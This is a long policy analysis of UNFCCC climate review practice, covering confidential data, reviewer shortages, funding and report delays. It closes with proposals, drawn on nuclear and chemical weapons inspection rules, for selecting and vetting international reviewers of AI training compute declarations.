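Desk reviews needed separate treatment because the 2003 code kept confidential data away from reviewers working at home. UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the implementation of Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003) left open how to handle them. UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions proposed by the co-chairs of the contact group* (2004) proposed a compromise in which countries would show reviewers the data on request during centralised and in-country reviews, but could withhold it at other times without breaking the reporting rules. If confidentiality had already blocked a desk review, the secretariat would try to give that country a centralised or in-country review in future.

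In 2005 the Kyoto Parties adopted rules, in decision 25/CMP.1, to stop countries from benefiting by delaying access to confidential data. The review team had to list in its report any confidential information it had requested but not seen. If a later team got access and found a problem, it could recommend adjustments for those earlier years too. No country could have a desk review for the final year of the commitment period, so every country faced at least one review in which the team could ask to see the data.

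Later reviewers could reopen an earlier year only if the report contained this note. Adjustments to earlier years could raise a country's recorded emissions but could not bar it from emissions trading, because only adjustments to the current year's inventory counted towards eligibility.

Late access could also help the country. If its records supported a lower figure, it could submit a revised estimate, at the latest with its 2012 inventory. The new estimate replaced the adjustment once a review team accepted it. But base-year adjustments became permanent once the country's allowance had been set.

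### What changed under the Paris Agreement

Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can ask for confidential data but cannot penalize a refusal. According to the UNFCCC, any access beyond the merged figures is voluntary. If a team doubts an estimate, it can at most write a recommendation or an encouragement, and the country's own number stands.

The system relies on countries' trust rather than on a penalty. UNFCCC's *Procedures for handling of confidential information* argues that governments and the companies that supply their data will share more if they know that reviewers follow clear procedures. That is plausible for a government worried only about leaks. But clear procedures do nothing to persuade a government that wants to hide a bad number, and rules that describe access as a favour may make it easier for that government to refuse.

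The Kyoto rules require refusals to be recorded, but the Article 13 code's rule on review reports is only that they must not contain confidential information. A team may still choose to mention that it asked for information and was refused. But if only some teams do this, readers can't assume that reviewers saw everything they wanted just because a report mentions no refusal.

The UNFCCC code for reviews of carbon trading between countries, under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, goes a little further. It requires reviewers to document any discrepancies they find in confidential data in their report, without compromising the data's confidentiality. But if a country has published a figure of 1 million tonnes and reviewers report that the confidential figure is 10 per cent higher, any reader can work out that it is 1.1 million. The team may have to say that two figures disagree without saying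 by how much.

Inventory reviewers have no matching instruction, but the practical difference may be small, because a discrepancy that breaches a "shall" provision calls for a recommendation anyway. Discrepancies that look suspicious but don't clearly break a rule are the most likely to go unmentioned.

### What a report might say

The sentences below are invented to fit these rules and do not come from published reviews. They show how much the wording affects what a reader learns.

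| Possible wording | What another government learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "The team asked for the plants' production data, which the Party designated as confidential, and did not have access to them." | The country refused a specific request | Whether the estimate is right |
| "The team examined confidential production data and found them consistent with the reported emissions." | Reviewers saw some evidence and found no conflict | Which records they saw and how closely they checked |
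| "The team found a discrepancy between confidential production data and reported emissions, and recommends that the Party correct the estimate." | There is probably an error | Its size, and whether emissions are too high or too low |
| No mention of confidential data | Nothing | Whether the team asked |

The discrepancy finding is the easiest to follow up. If the country corrects the error, its next inventory might show 2.3 million tonnes for the merged category, up from 2 million for the same year in the previous inventory. Other governments would learn the size and direction of the mistake without learning either plant's output, but only if the country doesn't change other estimates in that category at the same time.

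A refusal could also be useful to other governments, which can send the country written questions after the report appears. If the report names the gap, they have something specific to ask about. A standard line stating whether the team asked for confidential data, and whether it saw them, would reveal no secrets. Some governments would probably call the line shaming in a process that is supposed to be non-punitive, and a few might share less as a result. But without it, a country that shares its confidential data gets no visible credit for doing so.

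### Why a rival might or might not believe it

A sentence saying that the data were "consistent" is worth about as much as the check behind it. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the two plants' emissions are badly understated. Reviewers who see the plant records would catch such an error 70 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report a problem in 5 per cent of sound estimates. These numbers are guesses, but they show how the reasoning works. After a clean report, the chance of a bad understatement is:

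(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

After a clean report, the rival's suspicion should fall from 20 to about 7 per cent. If the reviewers saw only the merged total and would catch the error 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation shows it should fall only to 19 per cent.

The rival has some reason to use the higher detection rate. A mixed team shares responsibility for the text, and the next team might contradict a reviewer who helped to hide an error. Reviewers who criticise the country elsewhere in the report are also more believable when they clear the chemical plants.

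But the reviewers see only the records the country chooses to show them. If officials altered the production figures before compiling the inventory, the file would still match the reported emissions. A rival that suspects this should use something closer to the 10 per cent rate, however careful the reviewers were. To persuade the rival, the team would need evidence the country doesn't control, such as a supplier's records of natural gas sales to the ammonia plant.

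The rival also cannot rely on asking one of its own citizens who served on the team, because that person is bound to secrecy and may never have seen the data. Having a compatriot on the team may still reassure a government that someone it trusts would have objected to an obviously bad finding.

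## Too few reviewers, too little money and late reports

For their 2019 paper, Hanle and colleagues read the secretariat's annual reports and found that every year since at least 2006, the secretariat had asked governments for more reviewers, a wider mix of reviewers or better support for them. The shortage of reviewers had hardly eased in that time.

### From a name on the roster to a finished review

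In February 2019 the roster listed 1,939 people from 168 Parties, for reviews of every kind. Far fewer of them ever reviewed anything. For inventory reviewers alone, the numbers around that time were:

| Stage | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| On the roster | 1,147 | October 2017 |
| Passed every exam they needed | 519 | October 2017 |
| Invited to a review | 220 | 2018 |
| Did not decline | 153 | 2018 |
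| Finished all their work | No published figure | |

Refusal rates are better evidence of willingness than the fall from 519 to 220, because the secretariat invites only as many people as that year's reviews need. In 2016, 72 of the 289 people invited declined (25 per cent), as did 42 of 151 in 2017 (28 per cent) and 67 of 220 in 2018 (30 per cent). The rise is small enough to be chance, but each year, before work began, the secretariat lost about a quarter or more of the experts it had invited.

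Others don't decline but drop out later. Hanle and colleagues describe experts who "disappear" after the review week and leave their teammates and the secretariat's staff to finish their sections, though nobody seems to have counted how many do this.

The work also fell on a small group. Over the three years before the 2019 paper, 73 Parties supplied no reviewers for inventories or developed countries' climate reports, and another 14 supplied one each. Brazil supplied 38, China 31 and Japan 30. Only 503 people took part in inventory reviews between 2000 and 2018, although one year's reviews needed about 150. Some served on two or more teams in a year, and the paper describes widespread fatigue among them. It relies on what reviewers told each other in the corridors, because the secretariat had never reported on fatigue.

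The Paris training programme has produced many more qualified people. It had certified about 1,700 by mid-2025, according to UNFCCC's *Enhanced Transparency*, though the secretariat's own training update gave a slightly lower figure. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reported that a little over 300 experts carried out the 50 reviews held by the end of that year. Most of the other certified experts can't have refused to take part, because 50 reviews have room for only about 400 people. Still, the secretariat had trouble filling its teams. It said in UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) that a growing number of experts from developed countries were declining, and that this limited how well it could meet the rules on team composition.

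### The 2019 forecast and what happened

Hanle and colleagues also estimated how many people would be needed for reviews under the Paris Agreement. They started from 2017 and 2018, when 446 experts carried out 100 reviews of various kinds. If every Party submitted its first report in 2024, the secretariat would need about three times as many experts, or roughly 1,340, and 98 review officers instead of about 25. They assumed that a quarter of developing countries would choose a centralised review and that all other Parties would host a visit.

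The surge never came, because many governments reported late. Only 88 Parties had submitted by the deadline at the end of 2024. The secretariat's report to governments, UNFCCC's *Technical expert review of biennial transparency reports*, covers January 2024 to October 2025 and describes the problems that staff, Parties and reviewers met. The newsletter gives figures for almost the same period. Later figures come from Jean's *TER implementation and outlook* (2026) and UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the November climate conference.

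| Date | First reports submitted | Reviews held | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| 11 June 2026 | 133 | 82 | 51 |
| 17 November 2026 | 140 | 112 | 28 |

The newsletter counts a review as completed once the review week ends, even if the report is months away. The later figures probably use the same definition.

The secretariat has worked through most of the queue by taking longer rather than by finding three times as many people. In 2024 and 2025 together it held half as many Paris reviews as the 100 reviews of 2017 and 2018, with fewer experts. The comparison is rough, because a Paris review covers more subjects than an inventory review did. The forecast remains untested, because the secretariat never had to handle some 180 reports at once.

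The documents on the Paris reviews give no count of review officers to compare with the predicted 98. Hanle and colleagues estimated that paying reviewers would cost about US$4 million a year, but the proposal to pay them has not changed how the system works. In May 2026 lead reviewers were still asking developed countries to fund their own experts.

Second reports are due on 31 December 2026. The secretariat held 62 reviews between the start of 2026 and 17 November, a pace of about 70 a year. At that pace, reviewing 140 second reports would take two years, by which time the third reports would be arriving. The 28 first reports still awaiting review would add to that time.

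### How many reviewers the second round needs

In the first half of 2025, 225 experts took part in 29 reviews, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* (2025). That is about eight each. The UNFCCC newsletter counted 335 places on teams for 46 Parties by the end of September 2025, or a little over seven each. The figures below are estimates based on these averages, for 140 reports over two years. The last column assumes that 28 per cent of people decline, as in 2016 to 2018:

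| Assumption | Places to fill | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 experts per report, as in early 2025 | 1,090 | 1,510 |
| 7.3 experts per report, as up to September 2025 | 1,020 | 1,420 |
| Each expert covers two reports | About 530 | About 730 |

The number of invitations follows from a simple formula:

invitations = places ÷ (1 − share who decline)

Hanle and colleagues multiplied the number of places by 1.28 instead, which is too low. To fill 100 places, the secretariat would have to invite 139 people. If it invited 128, only about 92 would come.

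About 525 experts could fill the 1,050 places if each served once a year. In May 2025, 655 people were already eligible to review inventories, and others had qualified in climate policy or finance. The secretariat therefore has enough reviewers in total for the second round, but it may still be unable to find, for example, an energy expert who speaks French, has led a review before and is free in the second week of March. Having more people pass the exams would help with that only a little, and it would help more if those who have already passed agreed to serve.

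### Why qualified people decline

The UNFCCC pays the travel costs and daily allowance of experts from developing countries. Experts from developed countries depend on their government or employer for both. Nobody pays reviewers or their employers for the working time. As a result, experts from the richer countries are now the ones dropping out for lack of money. The newsletter gives this as a main reason for their refusals, and competing work as the other.

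A review takes months of part-time work before and after the review week. An employer may agree to the week but expect normal work the rest of the time, which is probably why many reviewers drop out. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked governments to release experts from their domestic duties at every stage of a review, according to the UNFCCC conclusions.

UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), which summarises what governments had told the secretariat by June, says that many developing countries rely on a handful of trained people and on foreign consultants to write their own reports. In a small country, the person best qualified to review a neighbour's inventory may be the only one who can compile the inventory at home. The two jobs are likely to conflict most around the end of 2026, when second reports are due and first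 reviews are still going on.

The secretariat's own budget makes planning harder. In 2019 its core budget, which governments fund through regular contributions, covered reviews of only about half of the 44 Annex I inventories each year. The rest depended on voluntary contributions arriving in time. The Paris reviews of 2024 and 2025 also relied on voluntary money, and the plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 are "pending the availability of supplementary resources". Because the secretariat fixes review dates months ahead, money that arrives late in the year may come too late to fund a review that year.

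Less money also means fewer future reviewers, because people who learn to compile reports are the natural recruits for reviewing them. The Consultative Group of Experts, a UNFCCC body that helps developing countries prepare their reports, could not afford its regular regional training workshops in 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts*. It ran smaller ones with partners instead.

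The United States, which could have paid for reviews and for its own experts, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It is hard to tell how much difference this has made. Lead reviewers were already complaining of "increasing financial constraints" in September 2025, and neither they nor the secretariat named a country as the cause. But the United States had given notice a year before it left, so it could have cut its support before leaving. The list of lead reviewers for the May 2026 meeting still included someone from the United States.

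### What delay does to a review

After the review week, the Paris timetable allows four months to produce the final report, or six if a developing country needs longer to comment. The secretariat had held 32 reviews by the end of May 2025 and had published 11 reports four months later. Up to 21 reports were therefore behind the normal timetable, though some of those countries were entitled to the extra two months, and few if any had reached the limit of 12 months from the start of the process.

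The situation seems to have improved since then. By 17 November 2026, 80 Parties had taken part in the public questioning that normally follows a report's publication, so the secretariat has probably published most of the reports from the earlier reviews.

The older inventory reviews had the same problem. In 2012 the secretariat blamed delays on reviewers' other jobs, the growing complexity of the work, long exchanges with Parties and the lack of experts. Climate negotiation sessions also pulled its own staff away from the reviews. Sometimes a team was still finishing one year's review when the next year's began.

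A late report is much less useful, because recommendations are mainly meant for the country to act on in its next submission. If a country's review week fell after the end of August 2026, its final report will normally appear after its second submission is due. Countries reviewed in the autumn can at least start on the obvious corrections from the team's draft list, but the 28 countries still waiting in mid-November will have even less guidance.

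Delay also makes the remaining work harder, because reviewers have to remember why they asked a question six months ago and a teammate may have stopped answering emails. Hanle and colleagues suspected that this puts people off volunteering again, in which case the delays would worsen the shortage of reviewers that causes them.

### Fewer visits and reviews in groups

Visits use the most people, because each country gets its own team. Jean told a meeting in Bonn in June 2026 that centralised and desk reviews would be the main formats for second reports. The secretariat will keep some visits for late first reports and special cases, such as when a Party asks for one.

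Centralised reviews save less than they seem to. In the inventory reviews before 2019, a visiting team typically had six experts for one country, while a centralised team had 15 to 17 for three countries, or five to six per country. Reviewers also still have to fly to Bonn. To use far fewer reviewers, the secretariat must give each one more countries. It did this in 2001, when 11 experts reviewed seven inventories together, but by 2019 it had gone back to about three countries per team. A reviewer who has to check two or three inventories in a week has less time to notice anything strange in each. A centralised team also cannot look at confidential files in the country's own offices.

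Desk reviews avoid all travel costs but are the hardest to staff, because experts working from home have to fit them around their usual jobs and get no daily allowance. The secretariat managed only about four a year before 2019. The Paris rules also bar desk reviews of a Party's first report after a new climate pledge. By 18 November 2026, 167 Parties had submitted new pledges, and for many of them the second report will be the first since that pledge. Read literally, the rule leaves few countries eligible for desk review in the second round, so most reviews will have to be centralised.

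The group review in Kigali in May 2026 was a centralised review held close to the countries concerned. Four separate visits with seven or eight experts each would have required filling about 30 places, while a joint team whose members each covered two countries would need about 15. These figures are estimates, not the actual size of the Kigali team. The format suits poorer countries because several of their inventory sectors are often too small to need a separate expert.

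Group reviews couldn't replace most other reviews. Lead reviewers want to repeat the model for least developed countries and small island states, but these made up only 27 of the 91 developing countries that had reported by June 2026. At four countries a time, that is about seven group reviews. The Rwandan government helped to organise the one in Kigali, as did partners including the UN Environment Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization. The secretariat would need similar help each time, so some of the saving is a cost shifted to others. Three of the four countries also lost the benefit of having reviewers in their own capital, where a question about missing data can go straight to the ministry that holds them.

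### Software instead of reviewers

In 2025, the secretariat carried out simplified reviews of 41 developed countries' inventories without outside reviewers. According to Torres (2026), *Report back on requests from the second BTR LRs meeting*, automated checks of the tables produced 7,712 findings, an average of 188 per country. With six experts per inventory, as in the older desk reviews, the 41 reviews would have needed about 250 reviewer places.

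Many of the findings were trivial. Three countries accounted for 1,544 of them, a fifth of the total, because they had left blank the cells that used to contain "NO", the code for a source that does not occur in the country. Torres, who works on inventories at the secretariat, suggested that trouble with new reporting software may have caused this. A human reviewer would have mentioned each country's blank cells only once.

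A computer can check whether a table is complete or whether a number has jumped. These checks don't establish whether a country's explanation for using an unusual emission factor makes sense. The explanation is in the written inventory document, and the secretariat has no money for experts to read it on the simplified timetable. Torres reported that 94 per cent of Parties were satisfied or very satisfied, but they were the ones under review, and a country with a weak inventory might be very happy with a check in which nobody reads its explanations.

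For 2027, staff proposed checking only the latest three years for odd jumps, and lead reviewers settled on five. This will reduce the noise, but the check will miss a suspicious change in 1990 or 2005, which many countries use as baselines for their emission cuts. The full review in the following year should catch such a change, so simplified reviews work well as long as full reviews continue. They don't reduce the number of full reviews, because they only fill the years in between.

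The secretariat has tried using AI to read the inventory documents, but Torres reported that the results from AI alone were not accurate and that staff would have needed a lot of time to confirm them. The secretariat used no AI in the 2025 reviews. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked it to test a few AI and other technical tools on the written documents, if money allows.

Such a tool saves time only if it raises few enough false alarms. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to read an inventory document and 15 minutes to check each AI finding. Checking 40 findings instead of reading the document would save ten hours, but checking 100 would take 25 hours, five more than reading it. Errors that the tool misses are a separate problem, because nobody will be looking for them.

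Torres named no model and gave no error rate, and results from 2025 are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The secretariat could test newer models fairly cheaply, because it has years of inventories with published review reports. It could run a tool on those inventories and count how many of the human reviewers' findings it reproduces and how many of its extra findings turn out to be right. To avoid testing the model's memory, it should use reviews published after the model's training data ends. The test would need only public documents, so the software would not have to process any country's confidential files.

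### Permanent staff and paid reviewers

Hanle and colleagues suggested a standing body of experts who would do the first analysis of every report. A smaller team of three to five outside reviewers would then question the Party, change the findings where necessary and take responsibility for the final text. For 140 reports, that means 420 to 700 reviewer places instead of more than 1,000. The same analysts would see many countries' inventories, so they would be more likely to treat the same gap in the same way.

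Governments would have to pay these analysts every year, and voluntary contributions are a bad way to fund permanent jobs. The analysts would also gain a lot of influence, because a team with a week will probably accept most of the draft it receives, even though the report carries the team's authority. That might worry governments that accept foreign reviewers partly because another government has vouched for each of them.

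Paying the existing reviewers would disrupt the system less. The estimate of US$4 million a year covers travel and working time for all experts, from rich and poor countries, but not the secretariat's review officers. The UNFCCC already pays part of this, because it funds developing-country experts' travel. Over two years, the estimate comes to about US$6,000 for each of the roughly 1,340 experts in the two-year forecast. That might cover a flight, a hotel and a modest fee, but hardly a consultant's normal rate for several weeks of work.

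The timing of the payment may matter more than the amount. The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for carbon credits from projects in developing countries, paid experts only when they had finished their task. The same rule would give reviewers a reason to stay until the final report. If a reviewer is a civil servant, the secretariat could pay the reviewer's ministry instead, which would make it easier to hire cover. Payment will not free up a reviewer who is the only person in a small country able to compile its inventory.

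Paying reviewers from a common fund might also make them more independent. At present a developed-country reviewer's own government usually pays, and it may have views about the country under review. Hanle and colleagues proposed that governments which supply no reviewers should pay into the system instead, on a scale similar to UN membership dues. Governments would have to agree to that, and many of them have ignored requests for reviewers for years. The secretariat could start with a much cheaper step, a small travel fund for qualified experts from developed countries whose governments won't pay. Within a year it would know how many of the refusals were due to lack of money.

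## Choosing reviewers for training compute whom rival states would accept

The climate secretariat has enough qualified reviewers but has trouble getting them to serve. A body that reviewed training compute would have far fewer reports to check, but most people who can interpret a frontier training log work for an AI developer, used to work for one, or might soon join one.

No international body reviews AI training compute, so the rules below for choosing reviewers are proposals. Some come from climate practice, and others come from two arms control bodies that send inspectors into countries that distrust each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply with the chemical weapons ban.

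### Who may nominate

Governments choose which of their own citizens may review other countries in the climate system, whereas in the nuclear and chemical systems they decide which foreign inspectors to admit. Under the model agreement for nuclear inspections, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the Director General sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to answer. IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors*, from the agency's early years, sets out almost the same procedure.

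The nuclear arrangement suits training compute better because a government whose developer is under review cares most about who will read the log, and a veto over its own citizens does not protect it. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so those governments' nominees would also tend to come from the same few companies.

A compute-review body could instead take open applications and choose the reviewers itself. It could also invite governments to endorse candidates from other countries, so that somebody still vouches for each reviewer, as on the climate roster. If the United States and China had both endorsed a Brazilian engineer, either would find it hard to dismiss that engineer later. Governments could still stop their own citizens from applying, for example through their employers, and a treaty rule probably couldn't prevent that completely.

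### Who qualifies

Exams like those for climate reviewers would partly work for reviewers of training compute, who would also need to know the reporting rules and a standard calculation. Software can test both. But some people have passed the climate exams and then been unable to do a review. A compute-review body could also give candidates a practical test, because it would need far fewer reviewers.

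Examiners could give each candidate an invented log. It might show the 100-day run on 25,000 chips from the earlier calculation, which comes to 60 million GPU-hours, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, while electricity records in the same file suggest 75 million GPU-hours. If the extra 15 million were used to train the same model, the total would be about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold. A good candidate would notice the gap and ask what else the cluster was doing.

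Candidates with no stake in the result are harder to find. Suppose 2,000 people can interpret a frontier training log properly. If three-quarters of them work for a developer now, 500 remain. If half of those hold shares they can't or won't sell, 250 remain. If one in five of those would accept a two-year ban on returning to the industry, the body has 50 candidates, and governments could still reject some of them. These figures are guesses, but each condition shrinks the pool left for the next.

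The body could ease the shortage by dividing the work. Counting chips and hours doesn't take experience at a frontier developer. Engineers who run supercomputers for universities or weather services could do it, particularly if companies kept the database of workloads that Dean and Larsen have proposed. People with that experience would handle questions such as which number format a run used, or whether two runs produced one model or two. A team of five might need only one or two such people.

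Self-declared conflicts of interest are tolerable when the secret is a chemical plant's output, but a reviewer's options in an AI company could be worth more than many years of salary. A compute-review body would need fixed rules, and it would have to check contracts and brokerage statements instead of relying on a signature. The rules might look like this:

| Reviewer's tie to a developer | Proposed rule |
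|---|---|
| Works or consults for one now | No reviews |
| Left one within the past two years | No reviews of that developer or its main competitors |
| Left one longer ago | No reviews of that developer |
| Owns shares or options | Sell them before seeing any log; no reviews if a sale is impossible |
| Has a partner or close relative at one | No reviews of that developer or its main competitors |

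The rule on shares should exempt broad index funds, since almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google or Nvidia. The table covers only money, careers and family, so it would miss someone who left a developer in protest, who may have no financial stake but a very strong opinion about the company. The body should not exclude people for their opinions, so it would have to rely on the other team members to balance such a reviewer, and on the state's right to object.

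### Who may object

Governments have no formal veto over individual climate reviewers. That almost certainly doesn't carry over to reviews of training compute, because governments will want to keep particular people away from their developers' logs.

The nuclear and chemical weapons rules both let a state refuse inspectors, but the IAEA must obtain the state's consent to each one. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the chemical weapons rules, under which a state that doesn't object to an inspector is treated as having accepted them. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team.

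| | UNFCCC | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Secretariat, from the roster | Director General | Technical Secretariat |
| If the state doesn't reply | No consent needed | No consent | Accepted after 30 days |
| Later objection | No formal right | At any time | At any time, effective after 30 days, but not for an inspection already announced |
| Repeated refusals | No rule | Director General refers them to the Board of Governors | Director-General refers them to the Executive Council |

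A right to refuse inspectors can do a lot of damage, as Iran showed in September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several nuclear inspectors. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that this removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for Iran, people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He condemned the decision as unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement permitted it. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors from the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

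The agreement's remedy is political, and it had little effect. The Board of Governors took no action against Iran when it met that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. A year later, Iran agreed only to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says*.

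A state that wants to end inspections doesn't need to object to individual inspectors. After attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were legally untenable. Inspectors had visited each undamaged site at least once since that June, according to an agency report described in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. But by September 2026, Grossi was telling the board that inspectors had no access to any declared facilities, according to The Jerusalem Post. Limits on refusals are therefore mostly useful against a government that wants to look cooperative while it weakens the team.

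Such a government will refuse the best people first. Suppose a compute-review body proposes 60 reviewers, of whom eight can interpret the technical settings in a log. A state that refused six of those eight would reject only 10 per cent of the list but remove three-quarters of the expertise that worries it. A cap on refusals should therefore apply to each speciality separately, for example by letting a state refuse at most a quarter of the reviewers in any one field. The body could also copy the OPCW's freeze, so that states cannot strike anyone off once a review has begun, and publish how many people each state has refused.

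When an inspected state's facility is in another country, the chemical weapons rules allow only inspectors whom both states have accepted. Under the same rule, if an American developer trained a model at a data centre abroad and each government refused a different 15 of the 60 people on the list, 30 would be left.

Governments can also exclude whole nationalities. The American statute *22 USC 8162*, as published by OpenJurist, bars nuclear inspections in the United States by nationals of countries that the Secretary of State has designated as supporters of terrorism. China isn't on that list, but Congress could write a similar ban for compute reviews. A treaty would have to say whether people excluded this way count towards the cap, because if they don't, a state could get around the cap by passing a single law.

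A state can also keep inspectors out by delaying their visas, so arms control agreements set rules for issuing them. The OPCW's members must issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. States that accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers, issue them for at least one year, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* would require a visa within 48 hours of an application. Climate reviewers have managed without such rules because a country rarely gains anything by keeping them out. A compute-review body would need such visa rules if its reviewers read logs at the developer's offices.

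### Who pays

Governments of developed countries pay their own climate reviewers' travel costs. Reviews of AI training compute shouldn't adopt this practice, because if the United States paid the American reviewer and China paid the Chinese one, each side would reasonably suspect the other's reviewer of working for the government that paid them. The arms control bodies pay for their own inspectors, and the OPCW also reimburses the host country for the inspectors' meals, lodging and transport.

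A compute-review body could do the same from a common fund, with contributions on a scale like the one Hanle and colleagues proposed for climate reviews. Developers could also pay a fee into the fund, provided they had no say in who reviewed them.

The arrangement now taking shape in the United States lacks that separation. In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with President Trump, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the companies agreed to dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for technical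 controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date.

The auditors have no binding deadline, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that hires its own auditor can also choose not to rehire it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a compute figure from a firm that the American developer chose and paid.

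The audits could still help with the shortage of reviewers. If they go deep enough, they will give some outsiders practice in reading developers' internal records. Those people would have a conflict of interest for a while, because a developer had paid their firm, but an auditor's conflict is easier to trace than an employee's and may fade sooner.

### What reviewers may do afterwards

Climate reviewers promise to keep confidential data secret after the review ends, and reviewers of training compute could make the same promise. Climate reviewers also go straight back to their ordinary jobs, which would be dangerous in compute review. A reviewer who has learnt why one developer's training run was so efficient may use that knowledge without meaning to after joining a competitor.

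A cooling-off period would bar reviewers from working for any developer, or for a fund that invests in one, for a set time after they last saw a log. Its length could depend on what they had seen. Six months might be enough for someone who had counted only chips and hours. Someone who had seen technical settings might wait two years, because many of the methods would be out of date by then. The body would have to pay reviewers while they waited, or few good candidates would apply.

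Cooling-off rules work poorly across borders, so they are much better at stopping leaks between companies than leaks to a rival state. If a Chinese reviewer went home and advised a state laboratory, the body would have to ask the Chinese government to enforce the rule, and that government might want the advice itself. The US government could be just as unwilling to enforce the rule against an American who had read a Chinese log.

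Reviewers also need protection from the country they have reviewed. UNFCCC reviewers lack immunity, which is a poor model for reviewers whose findings could embarrass a major power. OPCW inspectors have much of a diplomat's protection. The host can't arrest them or search their papers, and it can't sue them for official acts even after they leave. The OPCW's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from legal proceedings when keeping it would obstruct justice.

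Most of this would suit a compute-review body, but the protection for papers would not. An inspector's notes about a chemical plant may be sensitive, but a page of settings from a training log could itself be the secret the host is protecting. If the host couldn't check the papers reviewers took away, it would probably show reviewers very little. Reviewers could keep their personal immunity and agree to leave any notes made from a log on site.

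Another rule worth copying from the IAEA's model agreement bars the agency from passing what it learns to any state, with narrow exceptions for its own board and staff. Each reviewer would have to accept that they could not share what they learn with their own government, and the review body should dismiss anyone who briefed officials at home.

### A permanent inspectorate or a part-time roster

The UNFCCC relies on a part-time roster because it has well over a hundred countries to review and little money. A compute-review body would have a smaller and richer set of clients. Suppose that developers declare 100 models a year, and that a team of five spends 30 working days on each:

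100 declarations × 5 reviewers × 30 days = 15,000 reviewer-days a year

If each person can do 200 days of review work a year, the body needs 75 reviewers. The allowance of 150 reviewer-days per declaration is generous compared with the IAEA's model agreement, which sets the maximum for routine inspections by allowing one-sixth of an inspector's year, or 50 days, for each nuclear reactor.

At US$400,000 a person, including overheads, 75 reviewers would cost US$30 million a year. If they stay for five years on average and then receive cooling-off pay of US$250,000 a year for two years, about 30 former reviewers would be receiving it at any time, which adds US$7.5 million a year. The training run in the exam example would cost about US$120 million at US$2 per GPU-hour. All these prices are assumptions, but they suggest that the reviewers would cost little compared with the training they would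 check.

Permanent staff would make most of the earlier rules easier to enforce. The body could properly check the finances of 75 people, but not those of a roster of 1,700, and it could dismiss anyone who lied. Permanent reviewers would probably also be more consistent, like the standing analysts proposed for climate reviews.

However, their skills would become outdated because training methods change quickly. Someone who left a developer four years ago may not recognise what a current log records. Intelligence services could also easily identify and approach a small permanent staff. As Iran showed, a state can do a lot of harm by refusing a few experienced people when there are no obvious replacements.

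A permanent staff backed by a small roster of specialists seems the best compromise. The staff would do the counting, handle the records and write the findings. For anything unfamiliar, they could put a narrow question to a specialist from the roster, who would see only the extract needed to answer it. Roster members could then have shorter cooling-off periods, which would make it easier to recruit people with recent experience.

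### Three teams for one American declaration

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An American developer declares that its new model took 8.6 × 10²⁵, just below the limit. Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the true figure is above it. The body could send one of three teams:

- **No rivals:** five reviewers from third countries, with nobody from the United States or China.
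- **Paired leads:** one American and one Chinese lead reviewer with three reviewers from third countries, adapted from the UNFCCC's pairing of developed and developing countries.
- **Rival observers:** five reviewers from third countries, and a Chinese observer who watches them work but doesn't see the contents of the log.

To compare leak risks, assume that each American or third-country reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of passing on something valuable. For a Chinese lead reviewer, whose government might press for information, the figure is 10 per cent, and for the observer it is 2 per cent. An American reading a Chinese log would deserve the same 10 per cent. If the risks are independent:

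chance of a leak = 1 − (product of each person's chance of not leaking)

Whether Beijing believes a team's findings depends on how likely it thinks that team is to report a real breach. This example assumes Beijing puts that chance at 50 per cent for the team without rivals, 80 per cent for the paired team and 70 per cent for the team with an observer, and that 5 per cent of honest declarations produce a false alarm.

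| Team | Chance of a leak | Beijing's suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 4.9% | 18% |
| Paired leads | 13.5% | 8% |
| Rival observers | 6.8% | 12% |

The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. Adding the observer closes more than half of the gap in belief between the other two teams and raises leak risk by only about two points. The Chinese lead reviewer raises belief a little further but adds much more leak risk.

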